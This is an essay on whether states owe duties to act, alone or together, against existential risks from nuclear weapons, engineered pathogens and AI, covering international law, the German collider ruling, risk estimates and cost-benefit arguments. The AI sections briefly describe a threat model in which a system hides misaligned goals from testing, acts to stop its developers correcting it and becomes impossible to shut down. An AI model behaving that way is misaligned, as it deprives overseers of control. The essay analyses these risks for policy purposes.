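# State responsibility for existential risks from technologies no single state can control

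## The claim and the terms it depends on

Since 1945 states have built, or allowed others to build, technologies that might be able to kill most or all of humanity. Nuclear weapons were the first. Many researchers now put engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence in the same group, and writers in philosophy, law and security studies have asked what governments ought to do about these technologies. A claim common to much of this work is that if a technology could end humanity and no state can contain it alone, governments must act and must do so together.

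In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then the United Kingdom's deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes the stronger claim that international law already obliges states to regulate AI, because there is an uncertain but non-zero chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Several terms in this argument have more than one meaning.

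### What makes a risk existential

The usual definition comes from a philosopher. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, called a risk existential if it could bring about "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life", or could wreck, drastically and for good, that life's chances of developing well. More simply, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very serious harm on a world scale, from which humanity might still recover. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed an estimated 3 to 6% of the world's population, and the world recovered. (Some writers use "global catastrophic risk" more widely, so that existential risks are its worst cases.)

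Bostrom describes the seriousness of a risk by its scope, severity and probability. Scope ranges from a single person to nearly all future generations, and severity from barely noticeable to "crushing", meaning death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. An existential risk is one that has crushing severity and would affect all or almost all future generations. Probability is not part of the definition, so a risk can be existential even if it is extremely unlikely.

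Whether a global catastrophe is also existential depends more on whether humanity could recover than on how many people die. A nuclear war that killed 99% of humanity would be a global catastrophe by any definition, but it would be existential only if the survivors could never rebuild.

Extinction is the clear case of existential catastrophe, but most specialists think it too narrow a test. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives examples that leave survivors: a war or pandemic after which a much smaller population lives at subsistence level for good, an oppressive regime that takes permanent control of the world, or climate change that permanently shrinks the number of people the Earth can support. Each example depends on permanence, and nobody living just after such a takeover could be sure that it would last. Partly for that reason, Greaves leans, without claiming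 to have proved the point, towards a definition based on how far an event lowers the expected value of the future, given the evidence. Governments have to decide before the outcome is known, so a forward-looking definition suits them better than one that can be applied only in hindsight.

The wider definition requires value judgements, though. Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into extinction, permanent stagnation, a "flawed realization" of humanity's potential, and later ruin after a good start, and he accepts that nobody can identify the last two without such judgements. Governments would all recognise extinction, but they might never agree on which futures count as flawed. An argument for duties that bind every state is therefore stronger if it covers only extinction and unrecovered collapse.

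Official and legal writers often use the word "existential" more loosely. *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies through international law* (Wilson, 2013) applies "existential harm" to severe, permanent damage to the Earth, with human extinction as one possibility. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, on its page for *Existential risk and rapid technological change*, describes existential risk as the worst-case scenario at a global scale. It places this risk within the Sendai Framework, the voluntary agreement on disaster risk that UN member states adopted in 2015. A very bad pandemic might qualify under the UN description, but under Bostrom's definition it would qualify only if humanity never recovered.

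### Two meanings of "state responsibility"

When Dowden spoke of a global priority, he was assigning governments a job. This is state responsibility in the political or moral sense, in which a state has a duty to manage a danger, as a parent has a duty to look after a child. Saying that a state has this duty does not accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

International lawyers, however, use "state responsibility" to mean a state's liability for breaching an international obligation, with duties to stop the breach and repair the harm. The standard text is *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it under international law and breaches one of its international obligations. Conduct includes omissions,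 so a state can incur responsibility by doing nothing.

The Commission wrote secondary rules, which govern the consequences of a breach, and deliberately did not define the primary rules, which set out what states must do. The law of state responsibility therefore does not itself create a duty to prevent extinction. Such a duty has to come from a treaty, custom or some other source, and under Article 13 it must already bind the state at the time of the conduct. If no primary rule forbade a dangerous experiment, a state could permit it, see it go badly wrong and bear no legal responsibility, even if it had breached a strong moral duty and others condemned it. Druzin and colleagues try to fill this gap with two primary rules: the precautionary principle, that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm, and the human right to life. Whether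 those rules extend that far is a separate dispute.

Private companies and laboratories build much of the technology, and their conduct does not ordinarily count as the state's own. The state may still be responsible for its own failure to restrain them. Militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran in 1979, and Iran's leaders later endorsed the seizure. As the International Law Commission recounts, the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, held Iran responsible for the period before the endorsement because Iran had not done enough to prevent the seizure or to end it at once. The court took the same approach to polluters in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. According to the law firm Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, the court reaffirmed that private conduct is not attributable to the state, but that a state may be responsible for failing to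 regulate it with due diligence.

### Effort and outcome

Whether a state has breached a duty depends on what the duty requires. An obligation of conduct requires a proper effort, while an obligation of result requires the state to achieve the outcome. The International Court of Justice found both kinds in a single article of the UN's framework convention on climate change. Every party must produce and publish a national inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions, and a party that doesn't is in breach. Every party must also make its best efforts to co-operate in developing and spreading technologies that cut emissions, but a state that takes all the measures at its disposal does not act wrongfully, even if it misses the objective.

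The court observed that neither obligations of conduct nor obligations of result are inherently more onerous, and that some obligations have features of both. Judges measure effort by due diligence, which requires a state to use the means reasonably available to it, in proportion to the risk. The classification does not always decide the case. The International Law Commission cites *Colozza v. Italy* (1985), about a man whom an Italian court had convicted in his absence. The European Court of Human Rights treated the right to a fair hearing as an obligation of result, but then asked what more Italy could have done, which a court would normally ask about an obligation of conduct.

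The distinction still matters a great deal for a technology that no state can control. An obligation of result to prevent human extinction would put Uruguay in breach if a laboratory on another continent caused it, whereas an obligation of conduct requires Uruguay to do only what it can. An obligation of conduct also seems to allow a finding of breach while the catastrophe is still only a risk, because under the court's wording the wrong is failing to use the available means. This is useful because nobody would be left to claim reparation after an extinction. The drawback is that every state could meet its obligation and the catastrophe could still happen.

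### Three ways a danger can be beyond national control

People who say that no state can control a technology may have any of three situations in mind.

A state may lack control over a technology because the danger arises abroad. The United States government can regulate OpenAI and Google, but it has no comparable control over the Chinese developers of DeepSeek. Wilson argued in 2013 that bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI did not fit neatly within existing treaty regimes, so any country was more or less free to develop them without practical safeguards. The Council of Europe has since adopted a binding convention on AI, in May 2024, but Druzin and colleagues point out that it does not specifically address existential risk.

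The effects of some technologies can cross any border. A contagious engineered virus that escaped from a laboratory in one country would reach the others through ordinary travel, however safe their own laboratories were.

In the remaining case, even the state where the technology was made cannot recall it. Suppose a research group publishes workable instructions for making such a virus. Its government can prosecute the researchers and close the laboratory, but it cannot collect the copies. Bostrom describes an extreme version, an invention that is easy to make, vastly destructive and impossible to defend against. He calls it a "black ball" drawn from an urn of possible inventions. He suggests the atomic bomb might have been like this if it had not required fissile material that is rare and expensive to produce.

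Nuclear weapons show that a technology can fit some of these descriptions and not others. A government cannot dismantle another country's warheads or stop fallout at its border, but it can dismantle its own warheads decades after building them. A state cannot recall published instructions, so it must act before publication. AI adds a worse possibility, a system that nobody can shut down. Once that had happened, even an agreement among all the world's governments would come too late to help.

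### From a credible threat to a duty to act together

Set out in full, the claim has four links.

1. The threat is credible: the technology poses a real enough danger to humanity's survival to call for a response.
2. Governments have a duty to act on threats of that kind.
3. One state's action is not sufficient to deal with this threat.
4. Each state therefore has a duty to act with others.

The label "existential" affects all four. It lowers the probability at which a threat seems worth attention because, as Bostrom argues, even a small chance of losing everything could matter a great deal in practice. It also gives the duty to act more weight against other claims on a government's money and attention. It is less helpful on the question of sufficiency, because it makes it easier to assume that a danger to everyone must need everyone's help. When states act, the label can push them towards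 agreement or towards exceptional measures, a process that security scholars call securitisation. Bostrom warned that people could exploit speculative claims about risk to justify self-serving aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies and restrictions on civil liberties.

A reader can accept that the threat is credible and still reject the conclusion, because each further step in the argument needs its own premise. Asteroids are the standard counterexample to the idea that an existential threat always requires several states to act. A large enough impact could end humanity, yet Bostrom notes that any single state with a space industry could build a defence for the whole planet. In his other examples, more states have to take part. Managing the climate may take an overwhelming majority of industrialised and industrialising countries, and giving up a dangerous line of research may take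 every state, since a single defector could cancel the benefit. The number of states required depends on how the technology works and who can get hold of it, so it cannot be determined from the size of the possible loss alone.

Doubt also accumulates along the chain, so an argument with four fairly convincing steps can be more likely than not to fail. Someone who gives the threat an 80% chance of being credible enough, and each later link an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones do, should think the whole argument about 41% likely to succeed (0.8⁴). The figures are only illustrative, and even if the argument fails, a duty to co-operate might have a different basis, such as a treaty the state has already signed.

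Writers probably take the step from insufficiency to co-operation for granted more often than any other. A government that believes the danger is real, and knows it cannot remove it alone, might conclude that it owes the world a serious attempt at agreement. It might also conclude that it should build shelters, try to develop the technology before its rivals do, or threaten the foreign laboratory with force. The first three links do not rule out these alternatives. To establish a duty to act with others, one has to show either that joint action has a reasonable chance of working, or that a state owes the attempt even when it expects the others to refuse.

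## How credible a threat must be before a government has to act

The argument for joint action starts from a credible threat. Scientists can estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but their estimates do not determine how likely it must be before a government has to act. The fullest answer from a court came on 18 February 2010, when Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht 2010) ruled on a complaint that a physics experiment near Geneva might destroy the Earth.

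### The collider complaint

The Large Hadron Collider collides two beams of protons travelling in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre tunnel. It belongs to CERN, a research organisation that Germany and 19 other states ran at the time. According to one theory of gravity, collisions above a certain energy might create microscopic black holes. Most physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once, and pointed out that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere harmlessly. CERN's safety assessors, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, found no risk from black holes or from the other hypothetical objects they considered.

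The complainant, a German citizen living in Zürich, feared that a black hole might grow instead, and that the planet could have less than five years left. CERN has immunity from its member states' courts, and she directed her complaint at her own government. She wanted Germany to use its powers under international law to limit the collider to energies that older machines had already reached, at least until someone had disproved the warning empirically. She relied on the right to life in Germany's constitution, the Basic Law. The court has long held that this right gives the state a duty to protect, which requires it to take active steps to guard life against threats, including those from private parties.

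The court held that the greater the possible harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state must take effective protective measures. If many people could suffer severe harm, an early sign that the danger is developing is enough in principle to trigger this duty. If a scientific project could conceivably cause harm of "apocalyptic" extent, that outcome must be "practically excluded" (*praktisch ausgeschlossen*), judged by the current state of science and technology.

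The judges distinguished reasonable doubt from residual risk, without setting a numerical threshold for "practically excluded" or taking it to mean "impossible". Reasonable doubt exists when informed people can disagree about whether the harm will occur, based on scientific premises currently considered secure. The state must then make every effort to recognise the danger early. If the harm could be catastrophic or apocalyptic, the state must take suitable precautions against any comprehensible possibility that scientists are discussing or that experts cannot completely exclude. The state must also refrain from taking part in the dangerous activity itself.

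Purely hypothetical chains of events, which nobody can rule out with certainty, lie beyond the range of reasonable doubt. They leave only a residual risk, which all citizens must bear under the law. The court reasoned that a society built on science and technology cannot eliminate the last uncertainties in human knowledge. Large experiments in basic physics would hardly be possible if governments had to rule out every surprise in advance.

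A government cannot simply declare that a danger is residual, however. It must exhaust the available sources of knowledge and carry out a risk analysis with an expert assessment. It has to consider every tenable scientific finding, though it need not adopt every opinion, and its responsibility is greater when it enters territory that science has not yet explored. In the collider case the federal government had assessed the danger and concluded that science excluded it. (The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, also looked into the warning in 2008.)

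The standard for governments is demanding, but courts largely accept a government's conclusion once it has assessed the threat responsibly. They review the assessment without deciding the scientific questions themselves. A court will find a breach of the duty to protect only if the state took no precautions, or if its measures were wholly unsuitable or fell far short of what protection required.

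### Why the complaint failed

A chamber of three judges declined to accept the complaint, chiefly because the complainant had not shown that a violation of her right was even possible, so the court never ruled on whether the collider was safe. A chamber's order carries less weight than a judgment by one of the court's two eight-judge Senates. The judges also did not need the passage on apocalyptic harm to decide the case, so a later court could treat it more as guidance than as a settled rule. The chamber itself thought earlier decisions had already settled the constitutional standards.

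According to the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the court found the complainant "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about". Under the court's order, someone who raises a doubt must engage with the counter-arguments at an adequate technical level. A general distrust of the laws of physics is not enough, and neither is a demand that the government refute the warning. This complainant had attacked a theorem on which the collider's safety did not depend. She had also invoked an "atto-quasar" and "superfluidity", but by her own account nobody had published these ideas in this connection or worked them out even in outline.

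The judges also refused to accept a chain of events that was tailored to one experiment and that nobody could check independently. If they had accepted it, anyone could have stopped any research project by writing a warning tailored to it. Some scientists thought the danger possible, but as far as the court could see from the papers, they claimed only that nobody had yet refuted their models. Most physicists who had looked at the question rejected the models' premises.

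The size of the feared catastrophe did not help the complainant at this stage, because the court required some conceivable connection between the activity and the harm, even when the harm was the destruction of the Earth. The probability needed to trigger protection falls as the possible harm grows, but the need for a coherent account of how the harm could occur does not change. This explains how the court could require the state to exclude such a catastrophe in practice without requiring it to disprove every prediction of one.

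The court did not decide whether, or how far, the duty to protect applies when the danger comes from an international organisation to which Germany belongs. This question is directly relevant to technologies beyond national control.

### From Kalkar to genetic engineering

The standard of practical exclusion dates from 1978, when the court ruled on the law permitting a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The court accepted that science never offers complete certainty, only the best account that nobody has yet refuted. The chamber that heard the collider case cited the 1978 decision for the standard, for the idea that citizens must bear uncertainties beyond the limits of human knowledge, and for the view that elected bodies should decide whether to permit a technology.

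The chamber applied Kalkar to the collider but acknowledged that the cases differed in one respect. In Kalkar, everyone accepted that a reactor contains lethal radioactivity, and the dispute was about whether engineers could keep it from escaping. In the collider case, the parties disagreed about whether any danger existed, so the complainant had to provide more support for her claim before the government had to answer it. A technology can fall between these cases, and AI probably does, with dangers that are less established than a reactor's but less speculative than those alleged in the collider complaint.

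A government may also act on evidence too weak to oblige it to act. In November 2010 the First Senate of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the country's Genetic Engineering Act against a challenge from the state of Saxony-Anhalt. The court's press release, *Application for judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act* (2010), describes a "particular duty of care" on the legislature while the long-term effects of genetic engineering remain unsettled. Once modified material is in the environment, it is difficult or impossible to stop it spreading. The legislature had chosen to regulate, and the court gave it broad discretion to do so. Advocates of restricting a new technology have an easier case when the government agrees with them than when they need a judge to compel it.

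### How a judge can assess science that is too hard to follow

The American suits over the collider ended at an even earlier stage of the argument. Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer living in Hawaii, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish journalist, sued in March 2008, and a federal court in Hawaii dismissed their case that year for lack of jurisdiction. *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (Zyga, 2010) reports that the case failed again in 2010 because the plaintiffs had not shown a "credible threat of harm" and because the United States government did not control the collider. The requirement to show a credible threat resembles the German court's demand for a coherent account, but the German court also discussed what a government must do once someone has provided one.

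Neither country's judges had to decide whether the physicists were right. Eric Johnson's 2009 law review article *The Black Hole Case* examines how a judge could have done so. American law has its own sliding scale for preliminary injunctions, which halt an activity until a trial is over. The greater the need for protection, the weaker the plaintiff's case on the merits can be. Under one version of the test, the plaintiff must raise "serious questions" and show that the hardships tip "sharply" in their favour. The loss of the Earth plainly outweighs a delay to an experiment, so the decision would depend on whether the questions are serious. A judge might have as little as ten days to become familiar with physics that even well-trained physicists from other fields find difficult.

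Precedent gives plaintiffs some support. In 1946 a US appeals court heard a case about a Kentucky coal mine that might have caused a landslide onto a railway. The trial judge had refused an injunction, partly because a deadly accident would have required an unlikely coincidence. The appeals court reversed him, saying that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". But a landslide is a familiar kind of event that expert witnesses could explain to a judge.

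Johnson thought the usual methods for handling expert evidence would fail in the collider case. American courts ask whether a theory is testable, but the only test that could prove the critics right would destroy the Earth. Courts also consider whether other scientists generally accept the theory, but the plaintiffs were accusing those scientists of misjudging their own experiment. Cost-benefit analysis is also unreliable here, because very small changes in the assumed probability or in the value of a life reverse the result.

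Johnson proposed instead that judges examine the assessors and the structure of their argument. A judge who cannot follow the equations can still ask how new the underlying theory is, how long the chain of reasoning runs, how reliable the data are, and whether the assessors have careers at stake. Johnson grouped these questions under defective theory, faulty scientific work, credulity and neglect, and bias and influence. He cited the investigators of the *Columbia* space shuttle disaster, who blamed NASA's organisational culture as much as the foam that struck the shuttle.

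*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) traces how the safety case for CERN's Large Hadron Collider changed. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might, under certain assumptions. A CERN group answered in 2003 that black holes would evaporate, but a year later a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned this. CERN then commissioned new work, published in 2008, which relied partly on observations of dense stars that dangerous black holes would already have destroyed. All five members of the safety group worked in CERN's theory division. One of them, John Ellis, later called the conclusion of such reviews "foregone", although he also said that the public was entitled to see the safety arguments demonstrated.

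This record is a reason to examine the safety case more closely, though, as Johnson says, it is not evidence that the collider was dangerous. A group with a stake in the answer can still be right, and critics should want scientists to replace a weakened argument with a stronger one. Johnson's method is most useful for deciding how much to trust an official assessment, a question the German court declined to examine closely.

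### When the safety argument might be wrong

The trust placed in an assessment can have a large effect on the probability itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, began from the observation that a calculated risk is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

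where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose that it gives one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The calculation is

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of the total comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

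A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one isotope of lithium.

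An influential analysis for an earlier American collider used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. The Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because nobody would have been around to observe its destruction. They corrected the argument and estimated an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year.

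The weakest part of the formula is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails, because nobody knows this number. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the example above would give about two in a billion, only double the original figure. The formula shows that a government can learn little from a very small estimate unless somebody has also checked how reliable the estimate is, but it does not show that a risk is large.

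A safety case is more reliable when it rests on several independent arguments. The 2008 paper on black holes argued that they should evaporate, that any that did not would probably be unable to shed their electric charge (which would make the cosmic-ray evidence reliable), and that even if both of these points failed, astronomical observations ruled out the fast-growing kind. All three arguments would have to be wrong for the safety case to fail. Ord and colleagues still wanted further work on the chance of a flaw before the collider ran on the strength of that report. Their argument also makes the German duty to investigate more specific, because a ministry does more to exclude a catastrophe when it pays a separate team to look for mistakes in a reassuring report than when it only files the report.

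### What experts say about AI

Governments have no calculation of this kind to check for AI. Physicists could start from tested theories of matter and gravity, but nobody has an accepted theory of how an AI system more capable than people would behave. Governments therefore have to rely largely on expert opinion, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes individual estimates of the risk that range from effectively zero to near certainty.

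The figures most often quoted come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for one of its questions, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. More recent figures come from forecasters and from individuals. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a forecast from Metaculus, a public prediction platform, and the estimate of Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning researcher and one of the best-known sceptics. Higher numbers appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for a treaty, and in Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

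| Who | Estimate | What the estimate is of | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (1,321 answers) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, from future AI | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| Metaculus forecasters, March 2026 | About 3% | AI's share of a 5% risk of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | *The Economics of p(doom)* |
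| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01% | Existential catastrophe from AI | *The Economics of p(doom)* |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher, 2023 | 20% | AI turning out "catastrophic" | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | 10–25% | Something going badly wrong on the scale of human civilisation | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
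| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction, no period given | Klainerman |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI | 70% | Human extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Klainerman |

These estimates measure different things. A civilisation-scale disaster might leave most people alive, and "catastrophic" could include outcomes well short of extinction. The estimates also cover different time periods, and some specify none. The 2023 survey is also old by the standards of the field.

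Several of the estimates depend on what people, including governments, do next. Williams's figure assumes that they do not intervene. *The Economics of p(doom)* illustrates LeCun's view with a scenario called "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI", in which the danger stays low because developers do not build the dangerous kind of system. For deciding whether a government must act, the useful estimate is the risk if it does nothing. An estimate that is low because it assumes people will act sensibly can't show that rules are unnecessary, since rules may be part of why they do.

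Estimates also depend on who is asked. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's average estimate before the talks was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean, but people who attend an event on existential risk are not a random sample. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with ideas from AI safety research were also the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry or, just as possibly, worried people may seek out the arguments. It is hard to tell which from a survey taken at one moment.

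The formula for flawed arguments pulls these estimates towards the middle. LeCun's upper limit is one in ten thousand. If his reasoning had a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case were 5% (the median in the 2023 survey), the combined estimate would be about 0.5%, fifty times his limit. Likewise, someone whose argument implies a 50% risk, but who gives it only an even chance of being sound and would otherwise say 1%, should arrive at about 25%. The inputs here are invented, but staying near either end of the range requires great confidence in one's own reasoning.

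### How AI would fare under the courts' tests

Under the German approach, a complainant would first need a coherent account of how AI could cause extinction. Researchers have published a fairly detailed one, in which developers build a system more capable than people at most tasks, its goals differ from theirs in a way that testing does not detect, and it acts to stop them from correcting it. Critics dispute every step, and defenders reply in print. That is much more than the collider complainant offered, and it would probably meet this first requirement. It would be harder to meet the requirement that others can check the causal chain independently. Researchers can test today's systems for hidden goals or resistance to correction, but nobody can safely test the last step.

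The next question would be whether reasonable doubt exists, and on this AI differs sharply from the collider. Most physicists who had studied the black-hole scenario rejected its premises. Among AI researchers surveyed, the median answer was 5%, and more than a third gave a chance of at least 10%. In May 2023, hundreds of prominent researchers and executives signed a statement that treated extinction from AI as a risk on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. A government would probably struggle to justify calling a danger "practically excluded" when so many of the relevant experts put its probability in whole percentage points. It could cite LeCun, but it would have to explain why it preferred his view to the others.

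The duty to investigate would therefore almost certainly apply. A duty to take suitable precautions would seem to follow too, although a complainant would find it much harder to enforce. German judges let the executive weigh conflicting scientific opinion, and a government that had commissioned a proper assessment and passed a serious AI law could defend itself even if the law was weak. The court's language is stricter where a state funds or builds the most dangerous systems itself, because the state must then refrain from doing so. However, the court was writing about a scientific project, and its language might not fully carry over to commercial products or to systems built in another country.

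Under the American test, AI would pose a more credible threat of harm than the collider did. The United States also has authority over the leading American developers that it never had over CERN, so the second ground for dismissal would be weaker. A plaintiff would still have to identify something the law requires the government to do.

Johnson's questions about people and institutions have mixed answers for AI. Confidence in both warnings and reassurances should be lower because the theory is new, the chain of argument is long, and many of the experts have money or reputations at stake. The direction of the bias is less obvious than it was at CERN. Johnson quotes a CERN official who said that staff were told to describe the probability of disaster as zero, while the head of an AI company has publicly put it at 10 to 25%. People seldom exaggerate the danger of their own product, which makes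 the admission more believable. It could still serve a company's interests if talk of danger makes its systems sound powerful or leads to rules that smaller rivals cannot afford.

### Whether any alarming story would do

The coherence requirement does not relax as the stakes rise, so it rules out most imagined catastrophes. Without it, anyone could oblige a government to act by inventing a story about extinction. If extinction is bad enough, the required probability falls close to zero, and no government can prove that a probability is zero. Under the requirement, a person who says that a new bridge will end the world, for example, must explain how in terms that engineers can examine.

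Ord and colleagues answer the objection differently. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but with no plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. The possibilities may not cancel out for AI, because an advanced system could plausibly cause a catastrophe or help to prevent one, such as a pandemic. A government has to compare those chances rather than assume they balance, which is another reason to investigate before imposing a ban.

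A government can reasonably be required to read the research and commission an independent review when it receives a coherent warning, even if it thinks the warning is probably mistaken, because this takes only a few officials and a modest budget. Closing an industry costs more, so it would need a stronger case. The collider complainant asked for a restriction on the experiment without first giving the government something it could usefully investigate.

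The German test will sometimes reject a warning too soon. In 1999 physicists gave assurances that no machine could create black holes, so a court applying the test would probably have rejected a claim from someone who feared that a collider might. Within two years, physicists had raised the possibility in the scientific literature. The black holes still appear to be harmless, but the assurance was wrong, and a government that never revisited the question would not have found out.

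## What governments owe the living and the unborn

A government that has investigated a warning and found it credible still has to decide how much to spend or what to forbid in response. The German court could point to a right to life in a written constitution. Philosophers and economists have looked for a duty that would hold without one. They have started from the purpose of government, what citizens would pay for their own safety, the people who might live later, or prudence when nobody knows the odds. These approaches differ enormously in how much a government would have to sacrifice.

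### Protection in exchange for obedience

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after a decade of civil war. He argues that people set up a sovereign to keep peace among them and defend them against a common enemy. In chapter 21, he infers that their obligation to obey the sovereign lasts "no longer, than the power lasteth by which he is able to protect them".

Governments seem to have a duty to act on existential risks. A government's authority rests on its power to protect, and a technology that could kill everyone threatens that power. A government that wants to keep its claim to obedience must therefore do what it can to reduce the risk from that technology.

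Hobbes held that a sovereign cannot do a subject an injustice, because the subject has authorised everything the sovereign does. A sovereign who neglects the people's safety breaks the law of nature and answers to God for it. The subjects' only remedy is to seek protection elsewhere once the sovereign no longer provides it. Protection becomes a duty that a government owes its citizens only with the later, democratic idea that governments answer to the people they govern.

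The argument is more sensible if a government's claim to obedience weakens only where its protection has failed. Taken literally, it would free everyone in the world from obedience whenever a danger arose that no sovereign could protect anyone against. But a government that cannot stop an engineered virus can still stop burglars and invading armies, and citizens who stopped obeying it would lose those protections without gaining any against the virus. Hobbes thought that people naturally obey whoever can protect them, so for this one danger they would have reason to obey some larger power that could control the technology.

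Hobbes described independent states as living in perpetual war, with cannons aimed at their neighbours. He thought this bearable because each state still protected its subjects' work, and he did not propose a world sovereign. In 1957 the political scientist John Herz argued that, because of nuclear weapons, a state's borders no longer protected its people. He later conceded that the territorial state had proved more durable than he expected. People evidently keep obeying a government that can't remove such a danger, perhaps because nobody else has offered to remove it.

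Hobbes argues that if a sovereign grants subjects a liberty that leaves him unable to provide for their safety, the grant is void, because he cannot have understood what he was giving away. On this view, no government could promise AI companies or virology laboratories permanent freedom from regulation. But the same reasoning would also void limits on detention or surveillance whenever a government claimed that safety required removing them.

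The Hobbesian duty also covers only a state's own living subjects. It gives Brazil no reason to protect Canadians, or Brazilians not yet born, unless doing so helps protect Brazilians alive today.

### What the living would pay to be safer

The economic argument also relies only on the interests of a state's own citizens, but it puts a figure on them. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a 2024 working paper by Shulman and Thornley, applies the method American agencies already use for road safety and air pollution.

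1. A government should fund a safety measure if the benefits to its citizens, valued in the usual way, exceed the costs.
2. Some affordable measures would reduce the risk of global catastrophe by enough to pass this test.
3. Governments have not funded most of them.
4. Governments should therefore spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

The usual way of valuing safety starts from what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. Now suppose that a programme cuts the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points for each of 335 million people, about the population of the United States. It saves 335,000 lives in expectation, worth $3.35 trillion at $10 million each. (In the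 case of a catastrophe, the programme would most likely save nobody, but there is a small chance that it would save hundreds of millions of people.)

Shulman and Thornley's own calculation is more cautious. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so an American's chance of dying in such an event is at least 5/9. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points and saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the US Department of Transportation's lowest figure, this is worth $1.27 trillion. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and is discounted at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

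Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimate that a package of measures would cost about $320 billion over a decade, and they budget $400 billion. More than half of the $320 billion is for pandemic defences that the Biden administration had already proposed. Most of the rest would pay for a network to monitor wastewater and waterways for new pathogens, with about $10 billion each for nuclear risk and for AI safety and governance. They find that the benefits exceed the cost on cautious assumptions, and by far more on the assumptions they consider reasonable.

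| | Cautious assumptions | Assumptions they find more reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of global catastrophe | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Annual discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit to Americans | $646 billion | About $8 trillion |
| Benefit for each dollar spent | $1.60 | Over $20 |

The result depends on the first row, and nobody has measured the effect of such a package. Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1 points by imagining many possible worlds that fit our evidence and asking whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. On the cautious figures, the package breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 points. They put the total risk over the decade at about 1.85%, so the package would have to remove roughly a thirtieth of it, which seems a modest requirement. Somebody who put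 the total risk at only 0.1% would have good reason to reject the package, because it would have to remove more than 60% of that risk to break even.

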